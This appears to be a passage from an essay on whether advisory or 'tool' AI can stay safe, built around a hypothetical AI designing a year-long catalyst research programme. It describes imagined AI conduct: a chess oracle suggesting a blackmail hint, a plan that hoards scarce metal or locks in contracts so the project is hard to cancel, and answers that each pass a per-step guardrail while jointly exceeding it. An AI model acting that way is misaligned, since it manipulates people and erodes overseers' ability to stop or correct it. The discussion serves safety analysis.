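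Chess programs are safe largely because they search only over legal moves. One commenter imagined a chess oracle that was free to suggest anything. It advised the player to ask the opposing grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, as a hint that the player knew about an affair. The oracle's search is no more powerful than a chess program's, but it has a wider range of actions and a model of the opponent's private life.

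Ngo also guessed that the argument fails for the Riemann hypothesis. The proof that a mathematician and Claude found in November 2026, which Williams discussed as a possible "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", only partly supports this guess. Ngo hoped that the first systems to do groundbreaking science would be much worse at gaining power than at research. Claude models are not specialists of that kind. With Schema, Claude Fable 5 completed all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games using 57% as many actions as people did. Ngo accepted that his reasoning would no longer help once systems were general enough to gain power easily, even if they were still better at science.

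Even if a system that only gives advice is safe, people may turn it into one that acts. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a tool which waits for a person to approve each step will lose to an agent that acts immediately. Agents should also become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. The gains from Schema fit this argument, since the models improved greatly when they could test their own hypotheses and carry out whole plans.

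### A year of research on one catalyst

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI to design a year-long programme to find a cheaper catalyst for making ammonia. With ten possible experiments each month, there are 10¹² possible sequences, and a good programme must also specify what to do after each result. Hubinger's argument applies here because no stored list could hold the answers. Even to estimate how likely a proposed programme is to succeed, the AI would have to predict how competent chemists, who plan ahead, will respond to each result.

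Wentworth and Yudkowsky would look at what the programme is allowed to include. If anything that raises the chance of success is allowed, it might include buying up a scarce metal before competitors do, or signing contracts that make the project hard to cancel. If it is limited to experiments from an approved list and a fixed budget, the request looks more like Ngo's chess example. The chemists can also check each experiment themselves, which would be much harder with a plan to transform the fertiliser industry.

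Scientist AI would estimate the prospects of each proposal and withhold those likely to cause the specified harm. But suppose the laboratory asks for advice every week for a year, each answer raises the log-odds of the harm by 0.1, and the guardrail's threshold is 0.2. All 52 answers pass. If the increases add up, the total is 5.2, which makes the odds about 180 times as high. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and say that developers must separately assume or check that the whole series of answers is safe. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers.

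Under Drexler's approach, one service would review the literature, another would propose the next month's experiments and a third would estimate their costs. Each would then stop, and the laboratory's managers would decide what to do next. Only people would pursue the year-long goal, but they would also have to do all the work of connecting the services' results.

Gwern's argument implies that the first results would make parts of the programme obsolete by March, so the laboratory would ask for a revision. Monthly revisions would then become weekly ones, so that the laboratory could use each result sooner. Eventually someone would connect the model to the laboratory's robot to save time, which would complete the eight-line loop.

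The laboratory could instead have a chemist approve every batch of experiments. If each batch takes a week to test, waiting an hour for approval adds little delay. Human approval of each action would be far too slow for controlling the plasma in a tokamak.
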